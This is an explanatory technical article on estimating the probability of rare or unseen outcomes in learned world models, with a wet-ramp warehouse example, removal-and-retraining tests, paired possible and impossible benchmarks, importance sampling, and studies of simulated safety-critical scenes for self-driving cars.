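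To see why this is a minimum, suppose that a type would appear λ times on average in a book of this length. Its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unseen types), f₁ and f₂. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then says that

(expected f₁)² ≤ 2 × (expected f₀) × (expected f₂)

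and dividing by 2 × (expected f₂) gives Chao's formula. The two sides are equal only if all types are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, more types are missing than the formula suggests. As *Statistical Methods for Estimating Complexity from Competition Experiments between Two Populations* (2013) puts it for birds, there may be a great many species so rare that nobody could hope to catch one.

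Spangher and colleagues add that their estimate covers only what their sampling method could have found. Likewise, an incident book kept by drivers who avoid the wet ramp can't be used to estimate how many kinds of accident happen there.

### Removing a known outcome and retraining

An audit shows which outcomes a model never saw, but not what the model does about them. A removal test measures this directly:

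1. Choose an outcome that is known to be possible and that occurs in the training data.
2. Delete every example of it, and add other data so that the total amount stays the same.
3. Train one copy of the model on the reduced data and another on the full data.
4. Compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the outcome.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) applied such a test to phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. These phrases made up 0.02% of the training utterances. Small language models trained without any of them still assigned them a substantial probability, apparently because the models had learned from related phrases.

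A test on transitions had the opposite result. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) removed certain state-action pairs from the training data for a small symbolic task but kept the states in other examples. Across 24 follow-up runs, the models scored about 1 for fidelity on transitions they had seen. On the withheld ones, they scored below 0.01 in most runs and never above about 0.13. Larger models, more data and longer training did not reliably help. This test is closer to the warehouse example, where a model may have seen wet floors and slips but never a slip on a wet ramp. The results may differ because English contains many clues about a missing phrase, while a symbolic task may contain few about a missing transition.

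The copy trained on full data is essential. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) removed the expression "let alone" from the training data of small models, which still learned something about its grammar from other sentences. But on a test of its meaning, models of this kind scored only 4.9% even when their training data included the expression. Someone who tested only the filtered models would have blamed the missing examples for a failure that had another cause. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94%, so the test was solvable.

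Researchers can also put examples back gradually to find out how many the model needs. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), models rated sentences with an invented verb worse than the originals if the verb had never occurred in training. The gap closed once the verb had occurred about 1,000 times.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to remove the examples only from a later stage of training. The model may still have learned about the outcome in the first stage, so passing the test is weaker evidence.

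Evaluators also need to report results separately for each type of outcome, because a single average can hide the types a model always gets wrong. *WorldLLM* (2025) tested a language model's predictions in a simple text game. Without added hypotheses about the game's rules, the model's top three predictions included the correct next state in 82% and 100% of cases for two types of transition. They never included it for the other four types, one of which was growing a plant.

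### Pairing rare events with impossible ones

A model that labels everything possible would pass any removal test. To prevent this, each rare but possible event needs an impossible counterpart, and the model should get credit only when it labels both correctly. With 100 pairs, a model that labels everything possible or everything impossible scores zero, and random guessing scores about 25.

The two events should be as similar as possible, because language models tend to favour words that fit the topic. For example, a test could pair "The parked truck slid down the wet ramp" with "The parked truck slid up the wet ramp". Pairing the first sentence with one about a talking cloud would test much less.

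*PhiZero* (2026) describes two video tests that use this design. IntPhys2 contains 1,012 videos in 253 groups of four, and each group shows two possible and two impossible outcomes of the same scene. LikePhys counts an error when a model gives an impossible video the same likelihood as its possible counterpart, so spreading probability evenly doesn't improve a model's score.

In most such pairs, the possible event is also the ordinary one, a weakness they share with the sentences about the laptop and the teacher. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) addresses this with a second set of videos, in which an expected event fails to happen but no physical law is broken. A model that treats surprising events as impossible will get these videos wrong, so they are the most direct test of the error.

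The wording of a test can also give away the answers. *TRAVL* (2025) criticises an earlier set of multiple-choice questions that offered one plausible answer and four implausible ones. It reports that the prompts steered models towards the implausible answers even when no video was shown. Running a test without its videos shows how much of a model's score comes from the wording.

### How many trials does it take to check 1 in 10,000?

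Suppose a model passes these tests and estimates the chance of a slip at 1 in 10,000. If that estimate is correct, then by the rule of three it takes about 30,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 slips, or about 960,000 crossings.

It takes far fewer trials to show that a claim is badly wrong. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 500, and the operator will reject the claim after two or more slips in 2,400 crossings. The operator then has a 95% chance of seeing at least two slips, compared with only about 2.5% if the claim were correct. A model that gives a real danger almost no probability is therefore much easier to catch than one that is wrong by a factor of two.

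An operator can also test many of a model's probability estimates together. If the model gives each of 1,000 different outcomes a probability of 1 in 10,000, 30 trials of each should produce about three occurrences in total. Thirty occurrences would mean that the model underestimates the probability of such outcomes about tenfold on average, although the operator couldn't tell from the total exactly how far off any single estimate is.

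Measuring the probability a model assigns to a rare event can take as long as measuring how often the event happens in the world. A text model's probability for "slip" can be calculated directly, but a video model may have to generate 30,000 videos before a slip with a 1 in 10,000 chance is likely to appear.

### Familiar situations with unfamiliar outcomes

Many systems include a detector for unusual inputs, which measures how much the current situation differs from the training data and slows the robot or calls a person if the difference is too large. This would help on the wet ramp if the detector picks up the change in the floor's appearance. It wouldn't help on the dry ramp, which looks just as it did on 300 earlier trips. The detector estimates how common the situation is, but the error is in the estimated probability of an outcome when the robot takes a particular action in that situation.

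Hidden conditions make the error harder to detect. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a model predicts what happens when a robot pushes an object. Its input describes the layout and the push, but the outcome also depends on friction, a delay in the controls and an error of up to 2 mm in the stated gap. The researchers simulated 80 combinations of these hidden factors for each input, and a detector given only the input cannot distinguish between them.

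Another kind of detector compares the prediction with the actual outcome. Because it needs the outcome first, it can't prevent the first mistake, but it can prompt a correction before the next. But a large prediction error isn't a reliable sign that something impossible has happened. For one pair of videos in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), three models had a larger error on the possible event than on the impossible one, perhaps because objects moved more in the possible video.

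A system can also detect a danger and still respond badly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated crashes. Two driving programs had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions, so the main problem was how they responded.

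### Choosing a correction by the reason for absence

If an outcome is missing because it is rare, more data of the same kind will eventually contain it, and smoothing can keep its probability above zero until then.

An untried action needs deliberate trials. One way is to choose the action at random in a small share of normal work, which restores positivity. If drivers crossed the ramp on a random 5% of wet trips, 300 wet crossings would take 6,000 wet trips, or about 60,000 trips in total. Separate tests would be much quicker. The testers could begin with an empty truck on a slightly damp floor and stop at the first loss of grip.

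Trials also need to continue as behaviour changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared a world model that kept learning from an agent's actions in a text-based science game with one that stayed fixed. The updated model predicted 84–86% of observations exactly throughout training, while the fixed model fell from 81% to 68%. The updated model also predicted 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed model. Each model made predictions about the situations its own agent reached, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

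When there are too many possible trials to run them all, a program can choose among them. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the results of machine-learning experiments and uses its confidence in the most likely result to decide whether to run each one. Its more confident predictions were more often correct. But a model that treats an unseen outcome as impossible will be confident because it has ruled that outcome out, and will skip the trial that could reveal the error. A safer method would also run some experiments at random and give priority to those where a mistake would be serious.

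The remedy for events that happened but left no record is better recording. Sensors that compare wheel speed with the truck's speed would capture near-slips, which may warn of real slips long before they occur. Similarly, when a chatbot is asked about recent events, a web search can supply information missing from its training data.

Finding out whether an action is forbidden usually requires asking a person. A supervisor can say in a minute whether trucks may cross the loading bay, whereas the Elkan–Noto correction needs an estimate of how often permitted actions are demonstrated, which the log can't provide.

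### When a trial would be dangerous

When a trial could injure someone or destroy equipment, a physics calculation can sometimes replace it. A parked truck with all its wheels braked stays put on a slope only if the friction coefficient between tyres and floor is at least the slope's gradient. For a ramp that rises one metre in ten, the minimum is 0.1, and the truck needs more grip to speed up or brake. An engineer can measure the friction by dragging a weighted piece of tyre across the wet floor, without putting a truck on the ramp.

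Written reports can also help. One reliable account of a slip on a similar ramp elsewhere is enough to show that slips are possible, though reporting bias means it can't show how often they happen.

If a trustworthy simulator exists, importance sampling can make it produce rare events more often without distorting the estimate. The program chooses conditions x with a probability Q(x) that favours dangerous ones, then corrects for this by weighting each result:

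slip rate ≈ average of [1 if the truck slipped, otherwise 0] × P(x)/Q(x)

where P(x) is the real probability of those conditions. Suppose oil leaks onto the ramp on one trip in 1,000, trucks slip on 10% of oily crossings, and they never slip otherwise. The true slip rate is then 1 in 10,000. An engineer runs 2,000 simulated crossings, half of them with oil, and sees about 100 slips. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 10%. Without importance sampling, that accuracy would take about a million runs.

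The method requires Q(x) to be above zero for all conditions in which a slip can really happen, a requirement much like positivity. The method also can't correct the simulator's physics. If simulated oil has no effect on grip, adding more of it produces no slips.

Simulations also have sampling zeros. In the robot-pushing study, some outcomes were impossible, while others were possible but did not occur in any of the 80 combinations. According to the paper, a finer grid of friction values, delays and errors could have given these possible outcomes a positive probability.

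Simulators make failures easy to collect. *ICPRL* (2026), which trains a model to solve physical puzzles, collects them by trying random actions, nearly all of which fail. The replays of altered robot actions described earlier use simulation for a similar purpose.

### Driving simulators that generate rare events

The largest recent effort of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, and nobody can stage enough of them safely.

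Waymo (2026) presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. The simulator can generate camera and laser-scanner data for situations that Waymo's cars had never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The announcement shows a variety of simulated situations but includes no measurements of whether the simulator improved the cars' driving.

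The flooded-road incident happened two months later, and Waymo responded by restricting where and when its cars drove. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes another pause five days later, before a forecast storm. The cars might have done worse without the simulator, but being able to simulate a flood evidently didn't ensure that they could handle one. Pausing the service was cautious, but it also means that the fleet, like the drivers who avoid the wet ramp, collects no data in such conditions.

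Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how driving programs behave in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts them on course for a collision in scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The test is closed-loop, meaning the program's actions change what it sees next. An open-loop test only compares the program's plan with a reference path.

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) inserted a threatening vehicle into ordinary recorded scenes and calculated a safe response. They then trained two programs further on 100 of the new scenes, mixed with normal driving. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* instead starts from rare events already in driving logs.

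| Program | Open-loop error after 3 seconds | Closed-loop collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 16.8 m → 2.0 m | 66.7% → 65.2% |
| SparseDrive | 2.0 m → 2.4 m | 52.7% → 28.2% |

The program that learned to match the reference paths hardly became safer, while the one that became much safer matched them slightly less well. Before this training, the researchers had also given SparseDrive nine extra manoeuvres. Without the training, these raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so having an evasive manoeuvre available was not enough.

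Seyam's team compared different kinds of generated scenes, using 50 of each. For its own method, the team searched for movements by another vehicle that would cause a particular driving program to collide, and discarded the 15% of cases in which the collision was unavoidable. The table gives closed-loop collision rates.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
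| The car recovers from errors in its own path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses, with a driver who doesn't react | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the program's own weaknesses | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Extra variety alone therefore helped only a little, and the best results came from scenes that combined a program's own failures with a correct response. The benefit was partly specific to the program, since DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8% when it trained on the attacks designed for SparseDrive. The two studies measured different starting rates for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, so their results aren't directly comparable.

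*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that training on dangerous scenes may bias a program towards worst cases without improving its driving more generally. The evidence is mixed. In Seyam's study, collision rates in ordinary driving stayed about the same. In the other study, SparseDrive's error after three seconds on ordinary recordings rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%.

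Generated scenes can also serve as tests. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to find starting positions from which a given driving program is more likely to cause a crash. Realistic pictures aren't enough for either use. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many driving world models model pixels, while training needs information about safety and how vehicles interact. Both collision studies tested the driving programs only in simulation and generated no threats from pedestrians or cyclists, so they don't show how much safer the programs would be on real roads.

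### Deciding which unseen outcomes matter

Nobody can test every empty cell. A simple rule is that an unseen outcome matters if

u × C > B

where u is the highest probability that the evidence allows, C is the cost if the outcome happens, and B is the benefit of ignoring it. Planners with suitable ambiguity sets make a similar comparison automatically. For the ramp, B is the five minutes that the robot saves by not taking the detour.

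| Unseen outcome | u | C (minutes) | u × C (minutes) | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on the dry ramp | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Slip on the wet ramp | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Near-slip on the wet ramp | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Collapse of the dry ramp, going by the log alone | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Collapse of the dry ramp, after an inspection | 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 0.01 | No |

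The last two rows show why u should be based on all the available evidence. An engineer who inspects the ramp can lower the limit for a collapse far more than a longer log could.

If an outcome matters, the robot should plan for it or someone should get more evidence, even though the outcome may be unlikely. By the rule of three, the operator can ignore wet slips after more than 3C/B (here, 600) wet crossings without a slip.

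Suppose a test crossing with an empty truck takes three minutes and a slip during a test does no damage. The 600 tests would take 1,800 minutes. If the ramp turns out to be safe, and loaded trucks grip as well as empty ones, avoiding the detour will save that much time over 360 wet trips. If trucks slip on half of all wet crossings, there is an 88% chance that one will slip within the first three tests, which take nine minutes.
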